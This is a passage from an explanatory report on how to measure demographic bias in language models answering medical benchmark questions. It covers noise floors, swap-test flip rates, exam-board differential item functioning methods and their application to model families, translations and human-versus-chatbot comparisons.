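The noise floor is the share of questions on which a model's answer changes when it gets the same question again. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a clinical agent, a language model that works through a case in several steps, from judging its urgency to prescribing drugs. The agent handled 16 invented cases ten times each, and the team recorded six yes-or-no decisions in each run, such as whether to admit the patient. Comparing each decision across every pair of runs on the same case gave 4,320 comparisons, and the decision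 differed in 374 of them (8.7%).

The floor depended heavily on the decision: it was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. It also varied from 2.5% to 23.7% across the six models tested. The models at the two extremes were the two smallest of known size, with 4 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, so size didn't predict the floor. An evaluator therefore has to measure it for each model and decision.

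Setting the temperature to zero removes most, and sometimes all, of the randomness. Three of four models on the team's own computer then made the same decisions every time, while a model the team reached over the internet still made different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons with itself. Taking the majority of five answers helped less, removing 39% of the original agent's floor. Testing at zero can also mislead if the hospital will use a higher temperature.

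These figures come from agents making yes-or-no decisions, so they don't give the noise floor for MedQA questions. But they make it plausible that much of the 20.3% in the MedQA study was noise.

### What a 20% flip rate means

Suppose a model decides whether each of 1,000 patients needs intensive care. When the patient's stated race is changed from White to Black, its decision changes in 200 cases, a flip rate of 20%. When it gets the same questions again unchanged, its decision changes in 150 cases, a noise floor of 15%. The flip rate therefore exceeds the noise floor by 5 percentage points.

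This does not mean that race affected 5% of patients, because a difference in how the model treats patients can raise the flip rate by much less than the difference itself. If the model recommends intensive care for a patient 80% of the time when he is described as White and 90% of the time when he is described as Black, the two descriptions get different answers 26% of the time. That is 8% for yes when White and no when Black (0.8 × 0.1), plus 18% for the reverse (0.2 × 0.9). Asking twice with the same description also gives different answers, 32% of the time when he is White (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 18% when he is Black (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). These two floors average 25%, so a 10-point difference in how often the model recommends intensive care raises the flip rate by only one point.

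Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this holds for any yes-or-no decision:

flip rate = average of the two floors + (difference in probability)²

If race shifted the probability by the same amount for all 1,000 patients, a 5-point excess would mean a shift of about 22 points, since 0.22² is about 0.05. The formula also shows why a low flip rate does not prove fairness. An evaluator who measured only the White patient's floor would compare a flip rate of 26% with a floor of 32% and might conclude that race had no effect.

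The excess also doesn't show which group does worse. To find that out, the evaluator needs to count the changes in each direction and apply McNemar's test, as in the GSM8K studies. If the Black patient lost intensive care in 130 of the 200 changes and gained it in 70, the test statistic is (130 − 70)² / 200 = 18, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. Black patients would get intensive care 6 percentage points less often. If the changes split 105 to 95, the statistic is only 0.5, and there is no sign of an overall disadvantage, though race could still be helping some patients and harming others.

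### A pain study that found almost no difference

Young and Matthews measured noise floors as part of their swap test in November 2026. They had 17 models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decide on painkillers, including opioids. Six of the cases were written for the study, and 50 came from Q-Pain, a clinician-designed set of pain cases. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman, and as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Some versions stated the patient's race and others only implied it with a name, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers then compared each group with White men.

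With 1,386 comparisons, some would look significant by chance, and none remained significant after correction for this. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction applied to each model separately. In all six, the model either rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. The differences in pain rating were less than 0.2 points. Changing the patient's identity typically raised the flip rate only half a percentage point above the noise floor.

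The evidence is strongest for the pain ratings. On the Q-Pain cases, the study ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The opioid results were less precise. In nine of 238 comparisons, the study could not rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. The correct answer in all 50 Q-Pain cases was to offer the opioid at the low dose, so the study can't show whether race affects a model's decisions about patients who should not have opioids.

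A swap test can miss bias when a model copies its answer from the question. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A copied number is the same for every race, so Young and Matthews removed the ratings from the main study.

Names can create the opposite problem. Gemma 3 appeared to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other name, Todd Walsh, were similar to those for the other groups. With only one name per group, the effect of a single name could have been mistaken for an effect of race.

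### Why other studies found differences

By contrast, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues concluded in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (June 2026) that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were biased. They changed the patient's race and sex in 286 published cases and found 14 significant differences in the models' accuracy. But they made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant differences.

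| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaier and colleagues | label or name | up to 23% of answers changed, against 2% for a neutral edit |
| Rawat and colleagues | label | no significant accuracy gap in four of five models |
| Xiao and colleagues | label and a story | accuracy gaps of 11 to 29 points |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | label, sometimes at odds with the case | 20.3% of answers changed, noise floor not reported |
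| Horiuchi and colleagues | label | 14 of 288 differences significant without correction |
| Young and Matthews | label or name | none of 1,386 differences significant after correction |

Most of these results are compatible. A plain label has little effect on the average accuracy or pain ratings of recent models, while a story about poverty or poor care can have a large effect. Similarly, in an emergency triage study that Young and Matthews cite, models changed patients' priority in harmful ways in response to homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history, but not race, language or insurance.

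Other triage results fit less well. In an earlier study by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The study did not report a noise floor, so some of these changes may be noise. An audit of 1,000 emergency cases, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, found systematic differences by social and demographic label in urgency, scans and mental-health referrals, which noise is less likely to explain. These decisions leave more room for judgement than an exam question with one right answer, so a label may influence them more.

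Swapping the stories between patients would separate the effect of race from the effect of the story. If GPT-4o also missed the cisplatin question when the patient with poor insurance at the community clinic was a White man, the story would probably be the cause. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

### What a changed answer can mean

If changing a patient's race or sex shifts a model's answer by more than noise would, the model may be at fault. To confirm a fault, clinicians have to agree that the right answer is the same for both patients.

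Changing a patient's sex or race should sometimes change the answer. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but slightly low for a man, so changing "woman" to "man" can turn a healthy patient into an anaemic one with the same test result. Ancestry can also matter, for example in deciding whether to order a genetic test. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences they found may reflect real patterns of disease.

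The question itself may also be defective. If it has two defensible answers, a model may be almost evenly split between them, and any small edit can change its answer. The noise measurements suggest that instability is concentrated in such questions. The agent made the same choice all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the noise came from the other 21. The instructions gave no criteria for the least stable decision, which concerned caution with controlled drugs.

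### Using shared flips to find bad questions

Questions on which several models change their answers are good candidates for review by clinicians. Suppose each of six models independently has a 15% chance of changing its answer to any question through noise alone. Four or more models would then change their answers on the same question only about six times in 1,000 questions. If it happens on 40 of 1,000, something other than independent noise probably explains most of them.

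The 40 questions may be close calls for every model, so the evaluator should ask each one several more times without a swap. If the answers still vary, the question may be ambiguous or missing information. If the answers are steady until the swap and then shift in the same direction, the patient's race or sex is the likely cause. Clinicians can then read both versions, without seeing the models' answers, and decide whether the right answer differs. If it does, the question is unsuitable for a swap test. If it doesn't, the models may well share a bias, because they learn from similar text.

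Deb Purkayastha and colleagues recommend that clinicians review changed answers, but to check the model rather than the question. Xiao and colleagues found that variants strong enough to mislead a powerful model often misled every model they tested. They screened with a weaker model partly to avoid collecting only such variants, which do little to distinguish between models. These variants are the first questions to read when checking the benchmark itself.

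Changing a patient's race or sex could also expose a prejudiced answer key if several models change their answers in the same way. In the invented question about a woman with chest pain after a long flight, the keyed answer is a panic attack. Models with the same prejudice would be marked correct, but they would answer pulmonary embolism if the patient were a man. A clinician who read both versions could then correct the key.

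## How do exam boards find questions that are unfair to a group?

Exam boards usually compare how two groups of candidates answer the same question, whereas a swap test compares two versions of a question. A gap between the groups is not enough to show bias, so boards compare candidates of about equal overall ability. If these candidates have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF).

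*The American Board of Family Medicine's 8 Years of Experience* (O'Neill, Wang and Newton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which Hispanic doctors get a medical question containing the word "spelunker" wrong more often than equally able White doctors. The Hispanic doctors might be less likely to know that a spelunker explores caves, which has nothing to do with medicine.

### Matching candidates on their total score

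The simplest measure of overall ability is the candidate's total score on the same exam. The analyst sorts candidates into bands by total score, then counts right and wrong answers to one question within each band. Analysts call the group that may be at a disadvantage the focal group, and compare it with a reference group. Here is an invented example with 400 candidates:

| Score band | Reference group, right | Reference group, wrong | Focal group, right | Focal group, wrong |
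|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the low band, the reference group's odds are 40/60 and the focal group's are 30/70, so the reference group's are 1.56 times as high. In the high band they are 1.71 times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. For each band, the analyst multiplies the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong answers and divides by the number of candidates in the band. The sum of these goes on top of the fraction, and the opposite products go underneath:

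(40 × 70 / 200 + 80 × 30 / 200) / (60 × 30 / 200 + 20 × 70 / 200) = (14 + 12) / (9 + 7) = 26/16 = 1.625

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. ETS converts the ratio to a scale centred on zero by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35:

−2.35 × ln(1.625) ≈ −1.14

A negative value means the question is harder for the focal group. In the course tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs explains that ETS ignores the sign and classes a value below 1 as negligible, between 1 and 1.5 as moderate, and above 1.5 as large. A board should drop a question with a large value unless experts can justify keeping it.

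The difference must also be bigger than chance would produce. The 400 candidates gave 220 right answers. The two groups are the same size in each band, so the reference group should have given about 110 of these if the question favours neither group, but it gave 120. The Mantel-Haenszel significance test gives this excess a value of 4.3, just above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the question gets a moderate flag. With half as many candidates and the same percentages, the value would be 1.9 and the question would not be flagged.

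Briggs applies the method to a real 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. Male students led by more than 5 percentage points on eight questions, but only two of these showed moderate DIF after matching students on total score. On question 20, one of the hardest, 27.8% of male students and 16.4% of female students answered correctly, and its DIF value was −1.45. The method also flagged a question on which female students led by only 3 percentage points. Male students had slightly higher total scores, so even a small female lead was unexpected.

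### Letting a question's difficulty differ by group

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the score bands with an estimate of each candidate's ability. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, with 0 as the average, and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. To look for DIF, the analyst lets b, or both a and b, differ between the groups and checks whether this fits the answers significantly better than shared values do.

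If only b differs, one group has the advantage at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. If a differs, the size of the advantage depends on ability and its direction can reverse, which is called non-uniform DIF. The chances below follow from the values Briggs uses to illustrate each kind.

| Candidate's ability | Uniform: reference group | Uniform: focal group | Non-uniform: reference group | Non-uniform: focal group |
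|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 23% | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 0 (average) | 50% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 (strong) | 77% | 56% | 82% | 65% |

The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss the non-uniform question because the focal group's advantage among weak candidates cancels its disadvantage among strong ones. Logistic regression can detect both uniform and non-uniform DIF. The analyst first predicts whether a candidate answers the question correctly from total score alone, then adds the candidate's group, then lets the effect of total score differ between groups. For question 20 on the mathematics test, adding the group clearly improved the prediction and the last step did not improve it further, so the DIF was uniform.

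In IRT, ability has no natural zero. If software analyses two groups separately and sets each group's average to 0, a real difference in knowledge will make every question look easier for the group that knows more. Analysts avoid this by putting both groups on the same scale using anchor questions, which they assume work the same way for both.

### What the medical boards found

At the American Board of Family Medicine, a panel of family doctors and a linguist, none of whom helped write the exam, reviews every question that a statistical test flags. A testing specialist helps them see which wrong answers attracted the disadvantaged group. If the panellists from that group can identify a source of bias, the whole panel votes on whether that source is an important part of family medicine. The panel would drop the spelunker question but keep a question on sickle cell disease that Black doctors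 found easier, because doctors need to know about the disease.

The board flags a question only if the odds of a right answer are about twice as high in one group as in the other and the difference is statistically significant. Odds twice as high correspond to about 1.6 on the ETS scale. The invented question above has a value of 1.14, so the board would not send it to the panel.

| Exam | Questions flagged | Questions judged biased, as a share of all questions |
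|---|---|---|
| Family medicine, 2013–2020 | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Emergency medicine, eight years | 16.0% | 1.7% |
| Paediatrics, 2021 | 2.8% | 0.4% |

In family medicine, the method flagged 374 of 3,487 questions, and the panel recommended rewriting or removing four. *Beyond the Score* (Joldersma, Kraus and Gottlieb, 2026) reports 597 flags among 3,736 emergency medicine questions, and a panel recommended deleting 62 questions. That is about 10% of the flagged questions, compared with 1% in family medicine. The questions may differ, but the panels may also define bias differently.

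Racial bias accounted for 53.2% of the emergency medicine deletions, and regional jargon or differences in practice accounted for 43.5%. The regional differences in practice resemble the problem of answers that hold in only one country, but they arose within a single country's exam.

*Identifying and Addressing Item Bias in the General Pediatrics Certifying Examination* (Dwyer, Brucia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the American Board of Pediatrics found no differential item functioning (DIF) by gender in its 2021 exam. The board flagged 2.8% of the questions for DIF by race and ethnicity. Twelve volunteer experts judged that one in seven of the flagged questions contained biased language, and recommended leaving those out of candidates' scores.

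Rubright, Jodoin and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1*, used logistic regression to flag questions on the licensing exam in 2019–2020. Experts then said which group they thought had done better on a question, explained why, and decided whether the reason was relevant to medicine. They judged every reason relevant, so the study found no biased questions. However, their reasons matched the statistics only where women did better on women's health questions. Any other flagged questions had no explanation that fitted the data, so the evidence that they were fair is weaker.

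### Twenty-one flagged questions at one medical school

Course exams get less scrutiny than licensing exams. Dale, Abulela and colleagues (2025), in *Are medical school preclinical tests biased for sex and race?*, used IRT to compare men with women, and White students with all others, on three exams at an American medical school.

| Exam | Students | Questions | Flagged for sex or race | Flags expected by chance |
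|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 520 | 49 | 10 | about 5 |
| Histology | 519 | 40 | 6 | about 4 |
| Physiology | 344 | 45 | 5 | about 4 |

The last column, which is not from the study, follows from testing every question twice, once for sex and once for race, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Dale and colleagues chose this lenient threshold because they considered it worse to miss a biased question than to review a fair one. The physiology result is about what chance would produce, but two histology questions had race differences far too large to be chance.

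Dale and colleagues report that the flagged questions favoured men and White students. But 14 of the 24 significant results (some questions had DIF for both sex and race) were non-uniform, which by the paper's definition means that the question favours one group among weaker students and the other among stronger ones. It is hard to see how all 14 could favour the same group.

Reviewers found that many of the flagged questions were vague or wordy, or had unclear images. These faults could affect some groups more than others, but many course questions may have similar ones. A fairer check would have reviewers assess a mix of flagged and unflagged questions without knowing which were which.

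The team also suggests that men did better on some anatomy questions because they are better on average at spatial tasks, such as rotating an object in the mind. Even if this is right, it does not settle whether the questions are biased. A surgeon has to picture structures in three dimensions, so spatial skill may be part of what an anatomy exam should measure. Difficulty caused by a blurred image, by contrast, would be irrelevant to what the exam should measure.

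### Difficult English in mathematics questions

A word problem can test reading as well as mathematics. In *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners in Math Tests* (2009), Martiniello compared fourth-graders who were learning English with their classmates on a state mathematics test. She used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each question's difficulty separately for the two groups, and measured how complex the question's non-mathematical English was. The more complex the vocabulary and grammar, the harder the question was for the English learners relative to classmates of equal ability.

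The effect was smaller when a question included a diagram that helped pupils understand the text. This is evidence that language caused the effect, because such a diagram reduces the need to read. But the study compared existing questions, which differ in more than their English. A stronger test would be to rewrite a question in simpler language and give each version to a random half of the pupils.

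### Why reviewers often find no cause

Some flags are due to chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study by the testing company ACT, found in simulations that the Mantel-Haenszel method produced false alarms at about the expected rate. If a board flags about 5% of its questions, a large share of the flags could therefore be false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more questions with real DIF. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the ETS rule for large DIF often missed it even with large samples.

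Repeating the analysis with new candidates can show whether a difference between groups is real or due to chance. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) did this for a widely used physics test and found that some questions were unfair to men or women across several samples. Reusing a question for years lets exam boards repeat the analysis, but it also gives candidates more time to leak the question.

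Real DIF can also be hard to trace to a particular word. Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, explain that it can arise when questions draw on different mixtures of abilities and the groups differ in those abilities. Suppose most questions on an exam test knowledge of drugs, but a few also require reading a long table quickly. Two groups may reach the same total score, one through faster reading and the other through better knowledge of drugs. The table questions will then show DIF even though nothing in them looks offensive or unfamiliar.

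O'Neill and colleagues describe another cause of unfairness that reviewers would struggle to see in a single question. One group of doctors might tend to choose answers about diet and exercise, while another prefers drugs and procedures. Each question could be sound, but an exam where drugs are usually the right answer would favour the second group. Balancing the number of questions with each kind of correct answer would help, if the board knew about these preferences.

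Even when a panel finds a plausible cause, it still has to judge whether that cause is relevant. According to Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning*, no statistical method can clearly separate harmless DIF from bias. Boards therefore need the panels, but the emergency and family medicine results suggest that different panels may reach very different verdicts.

### When most of the exam is biased

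Matching candidates on total score works only if the total is a reasonably fair measure of ability. Suppose 80 of an exam's 100 questions use needlessly difficult English, which lowers a second-language candidate's chance of answering each correctly by 10 percentage points, and the other 20 are fair. The candidate loses 8 marks on average, so the analyst matches this person with native speakers who know less. Their chance of answering a typical question correctly is about 8 percentage points lower than the candidate's would be if the English were plain.

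| Questions | Real disadvantage | Apparent result after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in difficult English | 10 points | 2 points harder for second-language candidates |
| 20 in plain English | none | 8 points easier for second-language candidates |

The analysis would mainly flag the fair questions. If all 100 questions had the same bias, it would find no DIF.

Boards sometimes remove flagged questions from the total score and match candidates again. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can worsen detection when the DIF is balanced between the groups. Zwick advises rematching if the pattern is unknown. In the example above, this would remove the 20 fair questions and leave a score based entirely on biased ones. A separate measure of ability, such as supervisors' ratings of the same doctors, could reveal the problem, but those ratings may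 be biased too.

The same weakness affects a conclusion about the family medicine exam. The flagged questions favoured minority doctors about as often as they disadvantaged them, and O'Neill and colleagues, who work for the board, call this strong evidence that the exam does not disadvantage doctors of equal ability. But the method itself produces some of this balance, because if two groups have the same total score, any marks that one group loses on some questions it must gain on others. An exam with the same bias in every question would also look balanced.

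### Fair to candidates, unfair to patients

DIF covers only part of fairness to candidates. *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's main rulebook, also covers whether candidates are treated fairly during the test, whether they can all show what they know, and whether each person's score supports the decisions based on it. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), from a handbook for testing specialists, likewise describes a fair test in terms of the people who take it. Briggs notes that a test can be unfair without DIF, for example if one group never had the chance to learn the material.

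These ideas all concern the candidates, not the patients in the questions. In the invented test where half of the Black patients had sickle cell disease, candidates of every race could learn the pattern and use it equally well, and the questions would then show no DIF. If Black candidates did better on them, a panel like the one in family medicine would probably keep the questions, because knowledge of sickle cell disease is relevant to medicine. Keeping them would be fair to the candidates but would not change how the exam portrays Black patients.

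DIF analysis can also miss errors in the answer key. If the key still gives 50 as the age to start mammograms, candidates who know the newer advice lose the mark whatever group they belong to. Nor can the analysis detect that the exam leaves out a disease, because there are no answers about it to analyse.

Boards deal separately with how questions portray patients, as NBME does in its guidance for question writers. ABMS (2024), the umbrella body for 24 American specialty boards, describes several such efforts. The dermatology board set a goal of showing skin of colour in at least 20% of its exam images and met it by 2022. The pathology board is removing race-based language from its questions but keeping details that indicate genetic risk. Neither change requires data on how candidates of different races perform.

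Evidence that one exam's questions are fair also doesn't extend to questions from elsewhere. Rubright and colleagues analysed Step 1 questions that candidates had answered under exam conditions. MedQA's questions come from exam-preparation websites, so this result can't show that they are fair, even to human candidates.

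## Do those statistics work when the test-takers are language models?

Thousands of language models have answered public benchmark questions, so there are plenty of answers to analyse. But DIF compares groups of test-takers, and models have no race, sex or nationality to group them by.

Asking models to answer as people doesn't solve the problem. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four models, including GPT-4o, filled in a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but not in the same patterns as human answers. Researchers have therefore turned to other groups.

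| Groups compared | What a flag could reveal |
|---|---|
| Model families, such as Llama and Qwen | a question that suits the way one family learned |
| Humans and models | a question that tests something different in a person and in a model |
| The same models working in two languages | a question that became harder or easier in translation |

These comparisons could help a reviewer find questions that depend on local knowledge. For example, models trained mostly on Chinese text might miss a question about American screening rules more often than equally able models trained mostly on English. None of the comparisons can show that a question is unfair to Black doctors or portrays Black patients badly.

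### Model families on five benchmarks

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) compared five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. It used existing answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks, including MMLU, which has medical subjects.

Their formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly has three terms:

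P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = η + b + δ

Here η reflects how well the model's abilities suit the question, b is how easy the question is, and δ is the extra advantage or disadvantage that the model's family has on that question. The software represents each model's abilities with 8 to 128 numbers, depending on the benchmark, and estimates them without using information about the model's family.

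Suppose η and b sum to zero for two equally able models, one from Qwen and one from Llama. Without a family effect, each has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If δ is 0.5 for Qwen and −0.5 for Llama, the chances become 62% and 38%. Zheng and Yang measure a question's DIF as the difference between the highest and lowest δ, which is 1 here if the other families' δ values fall in between.

They then tested whether the questions with the most DIF affect rankings. They split the models' owners (the people or organisations that had uploaded them) into two halves. They used the models from one half to find the questions with the least DIF, and those from the other half to see how the ranking changed when only those questions counted. They then swapped the halves. This way, no owner's models were ranked on questions chosen using those models' own results.

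The low-DIF version kept half the questions from each subject and difficulty level, weighted to preserve the original mix. Any shorter test will change some rankings, so the researchers also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix for comparison. The table covers pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Changed order on the low-DIF half | Changed order on a typical random half | Difference (points) |
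|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the order of two near-tied models on the full test was almost no help in predicting their order on the low-DIF half. Random ordering would reverse 50% of the pairs.

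The overall rankings hardly changed. Their correlation with the full-benchmark rankings was between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs changed order. The two results are compatible because large differences on parts of a benchmark can cancel out, leaving a near tie overall. If model A leads by 0.5 points overall but model B leads by 2 points on one half of the questions, A must lead by 3 points on the other half.

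Some of the effect is unrelated to family, because near-tied models from the same family also changed order more often than they did on random halves, by 10.2 to 10.5 points on the four affected benchmarks. For models from different families, the increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. A different method of adjusting for ability gave cross-family differences of 7.5 to 23.1 points instead of 16.9 to 28.6. The effect appears with both methods, but its size is less certain.

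No model family gained consistently from the low-DIF version. The result is a reason to be cautious about small score gaps, such as the half-point spread across the top nine models on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard, but it isn't evidence that benchmarks favour Llama or Qwen.

### Why Zheng and Yang don't call the flagged questions unfair

Model families may differ on a high-DIF question because the adjustment for ability missed a real skill. Families also differ in design, training data and how people usually adapt their models, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Zheng and Yang therefore neither recommend deleting the high-DIF questions nor claim that the low-DIF half measures knowledge better.

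In tests taken by people, a question can also be flagged because groups differ in a skill it is meant to measure. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) found that words linked to an advantage for female students, such as "summarize", tended to appear in questions about writing, which the exam was meant to test.

To look for a cause, Zheng and Yang paired 250 questions that showed high DIF in both halves of the owners with 250 similar questions that did not. Two language models, without access to the DIF results, labelled all 500 for ten yes-or-no features and three graded ones. The medical school study of 21 flagged questions had no such blind comparison.

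None of the ten yes-or-no features met the researchers' criteria for a real difference. The largest gap, for questions about space or time, was 9.6 percentage points with one labelling model's labels but 0.8 with the other's. The family effects were partly repeatable. Questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the owners were also in the top fifth in the other half 31.5% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Something about these questions seems to separate the families, but broad features of their content don't explain it. No human expert checked the labels, and the features may have been too coarse to detect, for example, reliance on American law.

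### The same question in eleven languages

With a translated test, the same models can be in both groups. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems, in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

For each language, they estimated every question's difficulty, its discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones) and its guessing rate (how often a very weak model gets it right). They then checked whether ranking the questions on each measure gave the same order across languages. In the table, 1 means exactly the same order in every language.

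| Property of the question | MGSM | Global MMLU, lowest and highest of six subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Guessing rate | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

Unrelated orders would give about 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven, so discrimination was only slightly more consistent than chance. Difficulty was more consistent, especially in science and medicine.

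Dhar and colleagues then looked for DIF between English and each other language. To put the languages on one scale, they used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank was most stable. On average, 48.3% of the remaining MGSM questions and 31.8% of the remaining Global MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than expected from the language's overall difficulty. Among these flagged questions, the chance of a right answer shifted by about 38 percentage points.

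These percentages leave out the most stable quarter of the questions, which served as anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share with DIF would be about 36% of all MGSM questions and 24% of all Global MMLU questions. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69% of the questions tested, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

Translation alone may not explain every flag. The DIF test assumed that all questions discriminate equally well, and a question can appear to have DIF when that assumption is wrong. Take two questions that a typical model has a 50% chance of answering correctly in English, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.5. If working in Swahili lowers the model's ability by 1, its chance falls to 12% on the first question and 38% on the second, even if both are translated well. Under the assumption of equal discrimination, the first question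 would wrongly appear to have become harder in Swahili and the second easier. *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF in TIMSS* (Huang, Bolt and Lyu, 2024) raises the same general concern about differences between countries in an international school test.

An evaluator who translates a medical or mathematics benchmark therefore can't assume that a question easy in English will be easy in Swahili, or that a question chosen because it separates stronger from weaker models in English will do so in another language. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the flagged questions. Retranslation is more informative, because a flag that disappears afterwards probably came from the wording.

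Model rankings were much more consistent across languages than the difficulties of individual questions. When the researchers used difficulties from one language to pick half of the MGSM questions, models' scores on that half in another language had a typical correlation of 0.949 with their scores on the full set.

### Students and chatbots on the same exam

Saying that a model "passes" a medical exam assumes that its score means the same as a doctor's. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI needs its own tests, points out that this is true only if each question measures the same thing in both groups. An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) between humans and models can test whether each question does.

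*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared students with six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The students had taken either a 22-question chemistry test or the 40-question mathematics section of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, giving 120 sets of answers per test.

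Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. Two chemistry experts then read the flagged chemistry questions. Chatbots did better than equally able students on questions with clear rules, such as tracking the concentration of a solution through several dilutions. Students did better when a question depended on a diagram or on what a phrase implied. One such question required the solver to realise that gas volumes measured "under the same conditions" are proportional to the amounts of gas.

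The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 questions in chemistry and 29 in the entrance exam, including all 20 that logistic regression flagged. But for each of those 20, the two methods found effects in opposite directions.

| Chemistry question | Students right | Chatbots right | Advantage by logistic regression | Advantage by Mantel-Haenszel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | students | chatbots |
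| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | students | chatbots |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | chatbots | students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | chatbots | students |

The two groups' average scores were close, about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, so matching on ability is very unlikely to turn a 44-point deficit on question 6 into an advantage. The Mantel-Haenszel labels are therefore probably reversed.

Zeinfeld and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to noise in the Mantel-Haenszel method. As a check, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times and counted false alarms. But by their counts, the Mantel-Haenszel method raised false alarms in 3.4% of tests on the entrance exam and 2.5% in chemistry, both below the 5% that its significance threshold allows. Logistic regression raised slightly more false alarms on the chemistry test.

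This check also misses the main weakness of the data. Random students answer independently, but 20 runs of one chatbot are likely to repeat the same mistakes. If the correlation between runs of the same chatbot were 0.8 (an invented figure), the 120 sets of answers would carry about as much information as answers from seven or eight independent test-takers. The large gaps in the table are real for these six chatbots but may not hold for others. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) found that chatbots differ from each other as well as from people.

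### Finding wrong answer keys from the pattern of answers

The same kind of data can expose a faulty question without dividing models into groups. On a sound question, strong models should agree with the answer key more often than weak ones. If 30% of weak models but only 5% of strong ones choose the official answer, the key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 114 models and seven benchmarks, including multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. They fitted two curves to the answers to each question, one in which an extremely able model would always agree with the key and one in which it never would. The better the second curve fitted relative to the first, the more suspicious they considered the question. GPT-5.4, after weighing the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious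 questions had wrong keys.

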